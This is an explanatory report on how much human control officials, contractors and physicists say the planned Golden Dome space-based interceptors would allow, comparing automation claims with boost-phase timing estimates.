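# Human control of Golden Dome interceptors: official claims and the physicists' timelines

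## Golden Dome, the boost phase and the kinds of human control

Golden Dome for America is a missile defense system that the United States Department of Defense is building to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. It would connect existing radars, satellites and ground-based interceptors to new weapons under one command system. The most disputed of the new weapons is the space-based interceptor, a rocket-propelled weapon that would wait in low orbit and ram a missile. Ideally, it would do so in the first minutes after launch, while the missile's engines still burn. With so little time, it is unclear what part a person could have in the decision to fire.

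### The order and the people in charge

President Donald Trump founded the program, first called Iron Dome for America, with an executive order on January 27, 2025. The order, *The Iron Dome for America*, gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to submit an architecture for the shield. The plans had to cover attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and include "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" ("proliferated" means numerous and spread out). Trump also asked for more tracking sensors in space, interceptors that work at the end of a missile's flight, and ways of defeating missiles before launch. The order has no provision on who, or what, decides to fire.

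Earlier policy had a narrower aim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), under the Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 reviews the United States sought to stop missiles from rogue states and accidental or unauthorized launches, and relied on its nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China. Golden Dome's wider aim affects human control as well as cost, because a defense against Russia or China could require hundreds of firing decisions at nearly the same moment, compared with a few for a defense against a few North Korean missiles.

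General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the program and reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. His office builds the system, but others would operate it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026) gives the operational lead to the Army Space and Missile Defense Command, in support of Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending the homeland. Northern Command set up a task force for Golden Dome, JTF-Gold, in January 2026. By October it had about 100 people in Colorado under Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who also heads the Army command, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Guetlein's written Senate testimony, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), says that his office builds to Northern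 Command's requirements and that Northern Command has placed a major general and other officers there. Neither the testimony nor the Congressional Research Service report names the officer who would have the authority to fire a weapon in orbit.

### Where the space-based interceptors stand

No operational constellation of these interceptors exists, and the Pentagon has not decided to buy one. In April 2026 the Space Force announced that 12 companies had won prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. The companies compete for prizes through four "gates", which Guetlein described to reporters on August 11, 2026 (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). Gate One covers the design and testing of components. At Gate Two a company must build hardware that can go into space, and at Gate Three it must prove that the hardware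 works there. At Gate Four it must demonstrate that the interceptor works as part of the wider Golden Dome architecture. The Pentagon would judge whether the weapon is affordable and scalable, and decide on production, only after Gate Four.

Guetlein spoke just after Gate One closed. He said that all the competitors looked set to continue, but that he had not seen the results. Later, on November 30, Bloomberg reported that defense officials had cut five companies from parts of the competition for weak performance at the first milestone, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems lost their places in the group writing software to control the armed satellites, though SpaceX stays in the hardware contest. Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace lost theirs in the group working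 on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft.

Flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, and the first to pass will receive another $40 million, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The fourth gate matters most for human control because it is the only one that requires an interceptor to work with the command system through which a person would approve or stop a shot.

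Guetlein told a House subcommittee on April 15 that if intercepting missiles in the boost phase from space proves unaffordable or impossible to scale up, "we will not produce it because we have other options to get after it". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026), which reported the remark in May, presented it as a change of tone from an order that had required the interceptors. Guetlein has maintained that the physics works, and his doubts are about cost and scale.

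The program's timetable also postpones the matter. On September 17 Guetlein described two stages. The first, due in 2028, would connect and improve systems that the military already owns, to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland" (a decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders). The second, due in 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons and better sensors. Guetlein calls the stages Epic 1 and Epic 2, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Defense Daily suggests that the 2028 version could be the present interceptor site in Alaska, slightly altered, plus Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and for the command in charge of nuclear forces. The Pentagon has not published the architecture, so this is the outlet's inference. The interceptor program aims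 to demonstrate something in orbit by 2028, but that would fall far short of a working layer of defense.

Officials repeated both dates in November. Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, also said the command system had passed several tests "with flying colors". But DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has released few specifics, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests included a person deciding on a shot, or how long the person took.

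The program's funding is less settled than its schedule. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion, of which $17.1 billion would have to come through reconciliation, a budget procedure separate from the yearly spending bills. Senate appropriators objected to this method, and their bill would add $9.4 billion to the roughly $400 million in the ordinary request. It also calls for an independent cost estimate. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that carries out the whole order. With neither bill passed, the White House asked Congress on November 23 to put $5 billion into the next stopgap spending measure, as Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*. The current stopgap expires on December 11. Holmes says the delay does not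 worry her, because the program is still spending money Congress gave it earlier. Guetlein had warned in August that the uncertainty was putting the program at risk.

### The phases of a missile's flight

The **boost phase** of a long-range ballistic missile is the first few minutes of flight, from ignition until the engines stop, before the missile releases its warheads. In the **midcourse phase**, the warheads coast through space, for about 20 minutes in the case of an intercontinental missile. In the **terminal phase**, they re-enter the atmosphere and fall toward their targets. Hypersonic glide vehicles also launch on a rocket, but then separate from it and steer through the upper atmosphere.

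The United States already has interceptors for the later phases. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, with sites in Alaska and California, aims at warheads in space. THAAD and Patriot are mobile Army systems that target missiles of less than intercontinental range near the end of their flight.

Defenders want to hit a missile in its boost phase, when it is easiest to see and is still a single object. Infrared satellites can detect its exhaust plume from far away. Once the engines stop, the missile can release several warheads surrounded by decoys, and in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because no air slows it. Guetlein's testimony lists decoys and multiple warheads among the growing threats, and the Congressional Research Service counts telling missiles from debris and decoys among the technical problems of missile defense. A hit during boost would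 deal with every warhead and decoy on the missile at once, and it would catch a glide vehicle before it could start to maneuver.

An interceptor on land or at sea has to start close to the launch site to catch a missile that is accelerating away from it. Launch sites deep inside Russia or China are out of reach from any border or coast, which is why there is interest in putting interceptors in orbit. But a satellite in low orbit circles the planet and cannot stay over a launch site. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has pointed out, according to Aviation Week, that only a small number of interceptors would be within range of the most likely launch sites at any given moment. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) indicates the scale in its title. The right size for the constellation (all the interceptors in orbit) depends on the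 adversary, so *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) presents a model that fits the constellation to different adversaries.

This geometry also affects the human operator. The interceptors keep moving along their orbits while the missile burns, and each second of delay shortens the distance they can cover before the boost phase ends, so fewer of them can reach the missile.

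The Space Force plans for space-based interceptors to engage missiles in the boost phase and in midcourse, as well as glide vehicles. The time available for a decision differs among these uses, so an official's claim about human control of "the interceptors" may be true of one use and false of another.

### From detection to intercept

An engagement in the boost phase begins when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The system then has to identify the launch. A satellite launch, a missile test and an attack can look much alike in their first moments, and a missile's path early in its climb does not yet determine where it will land. As more sightings come in, computers combine them into a track of the missile's position, speed and direction.

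The system uses the track to predict where the missile will be. This is harder than for a coasting warhead, whose path depends on gravity alone, because a missile under power is still changing speed and can change direction. When the track is good enough to aim an interceptor at a predicted meeting point, the system has a firing solution. It must then find an interceptor that can reach that point before the missile's engines stop, and a person or a machine must decide to fire. The order travels over a communications network to the satellite. The interceptor separates, burns its motor, corrects its course with its own sensor as it closes in, and collides with the missile. Other sensors check the result. If the missile has survived, another interceptor may try, or the later layers of the defense must try to stop it.

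Guetlein described a similar sequence in August. In Defense Daily's paraphrase, Golden Dome must gather the sensor data, interpret it quickly, pick the best weapon for each threat, close the fire control loop, carry out the defensive action and assess the damage. Permission to fire is not listed as a separate step and could come at several points. If a person gives it between the firing solution and the launch, they must do so within the decision time, the seconds between having a firing solution and having to launch the interceptor. The steps before the decision and the interceptor's flight after it take up most of the boost phase, and how much time is left depends on the physicists' estimates for each step.

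### What a person might decide

"Human control" can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ in what the person decides, when they decide it, and what happens if they do nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot ("human in the loop") | Whether to fire at this missile | After the firing solution, before the interceptor's launch | The interceptor stays in orbit and the missile flies on |
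| Veto ("human on the loop") | Whether to stop an engagement that the system has begun by itself | While the engagement runs, up to the last moment at which a stop command still works | The engagement goes ahead |
| Standing authorization | Under what conditions the system may fire by itself | Before an attack | With no authorization in place, the system may not fire by itself; once a person has given it, the system fires whenever the conditions hold |
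| Automation setting | How much of the process runs without people, from none to all of it | Before an attack or as one develops | The last setting stays in force |

The last column matters most when time is short, because a person with too little time will often do nothing. Under an approval rule, a slow or absent officer means a missed shot, and a nuclear warhead may go on to the later layers. Under a veto rule, the same officer lets the shot happen, and if the launch was a satellite or a test, the United States has destroyed another country's rocket. The two rules fail in opposite ways, although they are sometimes described as stricter and looser versions of the same safeguard.

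If the system pauses before launch so that a person can veto it, the pause uses the same decision time that approval would need. If the person can veto only after launch, no pause is needed, but the interceptor must be able to receive a command in flight and then turn away or destroy itself before it hits.

With standing authorization, a person decides in advance about a class of launches. During a crisis with North Korea, for example, a commander might permit the system to fire at any long-range missile rising from that country. The commander has hours or days to make that decision and can answer for it, but nobody assesses the particular launch before the system fires. How good this control is depends on how well the conditions of the authorization distinguish an attack from everything that resembles one.

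The automation setting selects among the other arrangements. Guetlein said in August that he wants "the warfighter" to be able to choose anything from no automation to full automation, and to move toward full automation as a fight speeds up. A middle setting might require a person to approve each shot, or allow a person to veto it. Full automation amounts to a standing authorization. Guetlein did not say in those remarks which rank or headquarters would choose the setting, or whether each layer of the defense would have its own. The second point matters because a setting that leaves a person ample time in the midcourse phase could leave none in the boost phase.

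Guetlein has said that the command system can be fully "human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as an attack speeds up. Physicists who have calculated the timing say a boost-phase intercept leaves seconds for a decision, or none. The dispute is over whether a person can assess an individual launch and approve or reject an intercept in time for the interceptor to reach the missile while its engines are still burning.

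## What officials and contractors have said about human control

General Guetlein made his most specific statement about human control on September 14, 2026, at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference outside Washington. He said the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" once an attack speeds up. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes both remarks. The essay supports the program and describes it from inside the defense industry.

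"Can be" is Gopalaswamy and Dant's paraphrase, so Guetlein's own wording is uncertain. Saying that the system will be under full human control in peacetime would be a commitment, while saying that it can be would only describe a feature that commanders may or may not use. The weaker reading is more likely because his remark about automation also uses "can". The essay doesn't include the question he was answering. He probably spoke on the panel "Defending the Homeland: Making Golden Dome a Reality", which AFA's *2026 Full Sessions* (2026) lists for that day. The panel also included Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees missile defense, and General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command.

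Guetlein was talking about command and control for Golden Dome as a whole. In the quoted remarks, he did not say whether he was including the interceptors in orbit. A listener could reasonably take "100%" to cover every weapon in the system, including those interceptors, which have the least time to spare.

### Guetlein's remarks from April to September

A surprise attack would start in peacetime, and Guetlein's aim for 2028 includes stopping a decapitation strike. In April Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, also listed accidental and unauthorized launches among the threats Golden Dome would defend against, according to the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). In each case, the first missile would probably take off while the system was still on its peacetime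 setting. An officer would then have to approve the shot, or switch to a more automated setting, while the missile's engines burned. Guetlein's description fits a long crisis much better, because commanders could raise the level of automation days before anyone fired.

On August 11, at a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, he had described the same idea without mentioning peacetime. He wanted the warfighter to select how much automation goes into the process, "from none to fully automated", because a fight can start to move "faster than human speed". Defense Daily reported the remark as part of a longer passage about THAAD, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, existing systems that the military uses separately overseas and that Golden Dome must run at home as one system. He didn't mention interceptors in orbit in that passage, although he discussed them with reporters the same day.

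Guetlein said the program uses artificial intelligence mainly to combine data from a wide range of sensors, including military, commercial and some allied ones. Hardly anyone objects to that use, and a person could still make the decision to fire. But his list of tasks for the system extended to carrying out the defensive action, and he applied the choice of automation level to the whole process. At the highest setting, then, the system would fire without human approval. The lowest setting, "none," presumably means that computers do the calculations and people make every decision, since nobody can work out an orbiting weapon's intercept course by hand in the time available.

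His public language had been simpler on April 23, when he spoke at Fort Story in Virginia, the first Golden Dome site that the Pentagon has shown to the public. *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he called for a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated". Major General Mark Piper, deputy director of operations at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, went further at the same event. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* paraphrases him as arguing that regional defense must move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed, to an automated network that could detect threats and respond in milliseconds.

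"Respond" could mean firing a weapon or just passing a track from one radar to another. Nobody can approve anything in milliseconds, so if Piper meant firing, he described a system with no human approval. His view matters because he is an officer from the organization that will use Golden Dome, and because Guillot commands both NORAD and Northern Command, which sets the system's requirements.

Between April and September, Guetlein's description of control went from "automated", to a range of settings, to full human control in peacetime. These statements could all describe the same system. They are weak evidence that the program is becoming more cautious, because he was speaking to different audiences about different things and has not announced any change in the design.

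### The Senate hearing of April 27, 2026

Four days after the event at Fort Story, Guetlein testified before the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces with Berkowitz and two other generals. Only three senators took part in the 64-minute hearing: Fischer, Angus King of Maine and Jacky Rosen of Nevada. They asked about the budget, the defense of Guam, deterrence, cybersecurity, interceptor stocks and staffing, but not about who or what would decide to fire an interceptor.

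King came close to the subject of human control when he asked Guetlein to explain how Golden Dome would work. Guetlein replied that American missile defenses abroad must be able to operate alone, whereas at home the military can network them, layer them, "automate it" and use artificial intelligence to get a better fire control solution. King interrupted to ask what would actually stop missiles coming from China. Guetlein said the system would combine many sensors and weapons, including directed energy, but that he couldn't go into specifics in an open session. Neither man returned to the word "automate". In context, "it" meant the kind of defenses the United States now deploys overseas, so the remark is weak evidence of how interceptors in orbit would be controlled.

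Rosen asked how the Pentagon would keep jamming and cyberattacks from corrupting the data the defense relies on. This matters for automation because software that fires by itself will act on false data unless some check catches the error. Rosen was worried that interference would weaken the defense, and she didn't ask whether it could cause a shot at the wrong rocket. Guetlein answered that the system has several layers and no single point of failure, and that some parts can now operate independently when cut off from the rest.

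Nobody at the hearing pursued the problem that answer raises for human control. If a weapon loses contact with headquarters, someone on the spot decides, the weapon holds its fire, or it fires by itself. A Patriot battery has a crew on the spot, but an interceptor in orbit does not, so a rule requiring human approval would disable it whenever an enemy jammed its link to the ground. The more the designers want orbital interceptors to keep working despite jamming, the more reason they have to let them fire without approval. Guetlein did not say that this part of the design applies in space.

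In his written testimony, Guetlein did not address who approves an intercept either. He wrote that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" and give the President real options in a crisis. This most likely refers to the decision whether to retaliate, which the President would have longer to consider if a shield stopped the first missiles. The officer who must launch an interceptor gets no extra time, and the President's additional minutes may depend on another person, or software, having fired within seconds.

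Human authority to fire did not come up in the public session in April, but the senators may have asked about it privately. Fischer mentioned a classified meeting about how the parts of Golden Dome fit together, and Rosen said that she would submit more questions in writing. The subcommittee met again on September 29, when David Mosher of the Congressional Budget Office testified about costs, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

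Even Fischer, who chairs the subcommittee, said at the September conference that lawmakers needed a better understanding of "just what Golden Dome involves", according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. The Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimate Guetlein has criticized for describing the wrong system, did not get a briefing from his office until September 25. That delay makes it less surprising that nobody has publicly specified who would fire the interceptors.

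### No unconditional promise

None of these officials promised that a person will approve every shot. Trump's order has no provision on the matter, and the commands that will use the system have talked mostly about connecting its parts. In February 2026 Guillot described Golden Dome's command and control as useful to American forces at home and abroad, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *state of the union golden dome* (2026). In October Lieutenant General Rafferty, who runs the Golden Dome task force, said that operators could take data from any sensor and pass it to the best available weapon, as Defense Daily reported. Such a network could work whether a person approves each shot or software fires without approval.

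Someone may have promised unconditional human approval elsewhere. Guetlein has testified in both the House and the Senate, and officials have briefed Congress behind closed doors. But his public statements make such a promise less likely. He has said repeatedly that commanders will want more automation as a fight speeds up, and the promise would contradict the range of settings he described in August.

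Guetlein claims that full human control is available in peacetime and that people choose when to give some of it up. This is narrower than a pledge to keep a human in the loop whenever an interceptor fires, so it would be unfair to accuse the Pentagon of breaking such a pledge. Testing the claim requires asking whether the peacetime arrangement could work for each kind of interceptor, and whether choosing the setting leaves people with meaningful control once they have turned the automation up.

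### What the contractors have said

Contractors have been blunter about the limits of human operators. Patrick Biltgen, vice president for space artificial intelligence at the consulting and technology company Booz Allen Hamilton, said at an online event in the summer of 2025 that "the human is the weak point in the loop," according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He thought a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, provided it went through proper verification and validation (checks that the software meets its specification and does what its users need).

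In SpaceNews's account, Biltgen said some scenarios would need full automation because of the pace of operations. This is an objection to people's speed rather than their judgment, so human judgment would still be useful where there is time to wait for it. He didn't say which scenarios he meant, and he noted that the government had yet to settle what Golden Dome was for. He did have interceptors in mind, though, since he acknowledged that missile interceptors with artificial intelligence unsettle some people, who imagine "angry space robots".

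Biltgen's condition about testing would be hard to meet. Engineers can check whether software tracks a rocket accurately by pointing sensors at ordinary launches, but they can't stage a Russian nuclear attack to check whether the software recognizes one. They would have to rely on simulations, which reflect their designers' beliefs about how the enemy will behave. He did not say what level of proof would satisfy him.

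At the Huntsville symposium in August 2025, his colleague Dan Wald, Booz Allen's director of artificial intelligence, proposed "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control". He said the software could recommend intercepts and the number of people needed could fall from a dozen to "two men in a can". Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) presented this as a plan for people to supervise more and act less, without necessarily giving up oversight of the decision to fire.

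Wald's description mixes two arrangements. If software only recommends an intercept, a person has to accept the recommendation before anything happens, so that person is still in the loop. "On the loop" usually means that a person can veto an intercept. It is unclear from Wald's remarks which arrangement he meant.

A smaller crew could save time, since a decision that passes through a dozen people can stall at more points, but each person would have more to watch. If an enemy launched 200 missiles and two operators divided the engagements equally over three minutes, each would have less than two seconds per missile. They could shut the system down if they noticed that something was badly wrong overall, but they couldn't assess the launches one by one.

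Rob Mitrevski, who heads Golden Dome strategy and integration at L3Harris Technologies, spoke at the same event as Biltgen. He said that artificial intelligence would be critical for deciding, within a very short time, which interceptors should go after which targets and in what order. He also described a shift from modeling and simulation toward "decision support" in real operations. Decision support formally leaves the decision to someone else, but if the software has already ranked the targets and assigned the weapons, an operator with no time to look for a better plan can only approve or reject the one offered. In the remarks SpaceNews reported, Mitrevski did not say who gives the final permission.

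These statements are more than a year old, and the speakers were describing what their technology could do, not a design the Pentagon had accepted. Booz Allen later became one of the 12 companies with prototype agreements for space-based interceptors, although it has reportedly since lost its place in part of the competition. People who lead artificial-intelligence work at such a company have a commercial reason to emphasize human operators' shortcomings, but their point about speed could still be right.

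Pentagon slides at the time also included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Officials showed the slides to more than 3,000 people at a closed industry day in Huntsville. According to Defense One, which obtained them, the officials didn't explain what the concept would mean in practice. One attendee said the reason for it was that a Russian or Chinese attack could be large and leave little time to sort through the missiles.

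Guetlein told the Senate in April that 11 companies were working together on the command software. Gopalaswamy and Dant wrote in October that the government "has not yet bought the decision". They had searched the public contract awards for the rule that would connect a sensor to a weapon, or for a test that would prove the rule works, and found neither. Both accounts can be true, because a company can build a network that carries an order to fire without knowing what will trigger the order. The rules may also be in a classified contract. But if Gopalaswamy and Dant are right, companies are building software for a range of automation settings before anyone has specified, at least in public, what the system may do at each setting.

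### The supporters' case

Supporters of automation have technical replies to the physicists' timelines, but their main argument about control doesn't depend on them. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that in a large attack there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot". Hundreds of missiles might rise together, with several interceptors able to reach each one. The system would have to assign interceptors within seconds while leaving some missiles to later layers, which no chain of command could do. The physicists agree that people couldn't decide each shot, and their calculations suggest that human control will fail, but the program's supporters think people should exercise that control earlier.

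On this view, people control the system by writing its rules. Officers, lawyers and political leaders can spend months deciding which launches the system may attack and what evidence it needs. They can debate difficult cases, rehearse them and change their minds, which an officer with only a few seconds to decide cannot do. Once the leaders have settled the rules and a commander has chosen the setting, the software carries out their decision, and they remain answerable for the result. Gopalaswamy and Dant want "rules written in advance for a machine in orbit", tested long before anyone needs them.

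Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians of incoming rockets. When a radar detects a launch, the system can sound a warning within seconds without human involvement, because people wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The example shows that a society can accept an automatic response to a missile, but a false siren only sends people to a shelter needlessly, whereas a false intercept destroys another country's rocket. Golden Dome's software could learn what an attack does not look like from many satellite launches and missile tests, but it would have no large attack on the United States to learn from.

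Supporters can also point to cases where the lack of a decision caused harm. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the drones that flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but couldn't establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A rule agreed in advance might have helped. Their example from Jordan gives the argument weaker support. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at the outpost known as Tower 22. It arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and the defenders fired no interceptor. A rule to shoot at anything unidentified might have saved the soldiers, or it might have brought down the American drone. Writing rules earlier solves the problem of authority, but the system still has to tell one object from another.

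Much of the supporters' case rests on the consequences of firing too late. Berkowitz told the Senate that "the cost of failing to defend our homeland would be infinitely greater" than the cost of Golden Dome. He was defending the budget, but the same reasoning applies to the decision to fire. An interceptor that waits for permission may arrive too late to stop a missile that may then destroy a city. The target is a rocket with nobody on board, so shooting at it by mistake would be embarrassing and expensive but, unlike shooting down an airliner, would not kill a crew. Neither Berkowitz nor Guetlein put the comparison in these terms, though it is the natural way to complete their argument.

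Let *q* be the probability that a launch is an attack, *L* the loss if an attacking missile gets past the interceptors in orbit, and *C* the loss from destroying a rocket that wasn't attacking anyone. If the interceptor always hits, holding fire has an expected loss of *q* × *L*, and firing has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *C*. Firing is the better choice when *q* × *L* is larger than (1 − *q*) × *C*. If *L* is a thousand times as large as *C*, firing is better once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1 percent, which would mean shooting at nearly every launch that the system could not positively identify as harmless.

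Almost nobody would accept that policy toward a Russian or Chinese spaceport, so something must be wrong with the numbers. *L* should be lower if interceptors in Alaska might still stop the warhead 15 minutes later, because letting the missile pass would then be less harmful than losing a city. *C* needs a larger correction. Russia or China might answer the destruction of its rocket with force, perhaps believing that the United States was trying to blind it before an attack, so *C* should include some chance of nuclear war. Both countries also send astronauts into orbit, so the premise that the target is unmanned is false for some rockets that resemble missiles in their first minute of flight. If *L* is only ten times *C*, the system should hold its fire until the probability of an attack reaches about 9 percent. The supporters' conclusion therefore depends heavily on who launched the rocket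 and what else was happening that day.

Rules could take account of this by requiring much stronger evidence before the system fires at a launch from Russia than at one from North Korea, or by forbidding automatic fire outside a declared crisis. This is the supporters' best reply, and it is a good one, because someone with months to think can weigh such differences better than an officer with seconds. But it works only if the rules exist. Gopalaswamy and Dant say no public contract yet requires them, and object that nobody has said who would switch the system from one setting to another.

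Some advocates base their case only on speed. In a summary of a panel discussion, Riki Ellison of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defense, wrote that hypersonic and cruise missiles reduce the time for decisions to less than human reaction time. That is too broad, because a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second takes 160 seconds to cover 40 kilometers, which gives a person considerable time to react. Any claim that people are too slow, or fast enough, needs to specify the weapon and the phase of flight.

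### Promises, conditions and endorsements

The table sorts the statements by how firmly each speaker committed to human approval. A conditional statement provides for human approval in some circumstances or at some settings. In an open endorsement, the speaker favors automation without guaranteeing that a person will approve a shot.

| Date and speaker | Words | Weapons meant | Form of control | Kind of statement |
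|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, Biltgen | "full auto mode" | Missile interceptors in general | None during the engagement | Open endorsement, subject to testing |
| Summer 2025, Mitrevski | "decision support" | The whole system | Software advises; final permission unclear | Open endorsement for assigning weapons |
| August 2025, Wald | "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" | Space-based tracking and interception | Probably a veto | Open endorsement, with supervisors |
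| April 2026, Piper | Paraphrase only | Regional defense | No approval, if "respond" includes firing | Open endorsement |
| April 23, 2026, Guetlein | "layered, integrated, and automated" | The whole system | Not stated | Open endorsement |
| April 27, 2026, Guetlein | "automate it" | Existing defenses, brought home and networked | Not stated | Open endorsement |
| August 11, 2026, Guetlein | "from none to fully automated" | The whole system; he named THAAD, Patriot and Aegis | Automation setting | Conditional |
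| September 14, 2026, Guetlein | "100% human-in-the-loop" | The whole system | Approval in peacetime, then more automation | Conditional |
| October 26, 2026, Gopalaswamy and Dant | "rules written in advance for a machine in orbit" | Space-based interceptors | Standing authorization | Open endorsement |

No official or contractor quoted here has made a firm promise of human control. Guetlein made both conditional statements. His August remark is the harder one to test because it allows for every level of automation, so it is compatible with any timeline the physicists might produce. If a person turned out to have no time to approve a boost-phase shot, commanders could select full automation, and his statement that the choice was theirs would still be true.

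The September remark is riskier because "100%" allows no exceptions, and a surprise launch in peacetime would test it. The remark would be trivially true of a system that never fires without permission, since that system is fully human-in-the-loop even if permission always comes too late. But Guetlein needs the officer to have real authority over the shot and the interceptor to still reach the missile.

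## The physicists' timeline from launch to intercept

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) contains the main public calculation of the timings that determine how long an officer would have to approve a shot after a surprise launch. Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois chaired the ten-member study group that produced it. His co-chairs were Laura Grego of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists, and James Wells of the University of Michigan. Two other members came from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

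The group published the first version of its report in 2022. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the report's conclusion that no American system had been proven effective against realistic long-range missile threats, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The group published a revised edition in February 2025, shortly after Trump's order.

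The group considered only attacks by North Korea, with either one missile or ten fired in quick succession. It left out Russia and China, whose forces it expected to be much harder to stop, so its figures apply to the easiest of the opponents Golden Dome is meant to defend against. It modelled the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. The group assumed that an interceptor in orbit would accelerate at an average of 10 g (ten times the pull of gravity) to 4 km/s. It calculated results for decision times of zero and 30 seconds, the longer of which requires a larger constellation.

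### When an interceptor can leave

The defense needs a firing solution before it can usefully launch an interceptor. The society's estimate of when it would have one goes back to its earlier *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (2003). Three members of the study group explained the method in a magazine article.

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) wrote in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that the warning satellites of the time couldn't see a rocket until it was 10 km up and checked on it only once every ten seconds, which was too slow for boost-phase defense. They therefore imagined a better system, using the most advanced sensors then in laboratories, that could see down to the ground and scan once a second. Thick cloud would still block its view, but dense cloud is fairly rare above 7 km at middle latitudes,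 so they assumed that the satellites would first see a missile at that height. A liquid-fuel missile takes about 45 seconds to get there and a solid-fuel one about 30.

At that point the satellites have detected a bright spot, which might be a fire or a jet aircraft. A missile moves mostly upward just after launch, but it soon gains a high horizontal speed that distinguishes it from either. The group built tracks from simulated sensor data and found that interceptors could be fired 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuel missile, or 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuel one. Tracking took 20 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile and 15 for the solid-fuel one.

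The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, made the same assumption in its 2012 report, *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense*, as Stein and colleagues note. The Council also thought it counterproductive to fire an interceptor any earlier. An interceptor fired on a poor track of the missile has to correct its course later, and the fuel for those corrections makes it heavier. The report drew fierce criticism for other reasons. George Lewis and Theodore Postol accused it of flawed assumptions and internal inconsistencies, according to SpaceNews. The firing times don't depend on that report because the 2003 group had already published them.

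The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. The 2025 group cites the 2003 study for its firing times, and more recent critics of space-based interceptors take theirs from the same line of work. Lamb co-chaired the 2003 group and chaired the later one. There is essentially one public estimate. It was careful and deliberately optimistic, but it was made more than twenty years ago for a hypothetical sensor, and later authors have kept it.

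### When it is too late to hit the missile

An interceptor has to hit the missile before its engines would normally stop, because a hit wrecks the booster but will probably leave the warhead intact, and the warhead keeps the speed it already has. *Space-based Missile Defense*, a technical paper from MIT (Wright 2026), gives figures for a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km. If the thrust ends four seconds early, the warhead still travels about 8,000 km, enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. If it ends five seconds early, the warhead travels 7,500 km. To keep the warhead from reaching Alaska, the defense would have to stop the engines about 12 seconds early.

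The American Physical Society group therefore used different deadlines for different parts of the country. An interceptor must hit the Hwasong-15 within 285 seconds of launch if the defense leaves Alaska and the northern parts of the other states unprotected. Protecting northern cities shortens the deadline to 275 seconds, and protecting Alaska shortens it to 260. For the Hwasong-18, the corresponding deadlines are 165, 155 and 145 seconds. The defense doesn't know the target while the missile is still burning, so a commander who wants to protect Alaska has to treat every launch as if it were headed there.

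Russian launch sites can leave even less time. In *The "Golden Dome"*, an invited talk to the society, Lamb (2026) said that a missile from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. A typical solid-fuel missile can burn for about 170 seconds.

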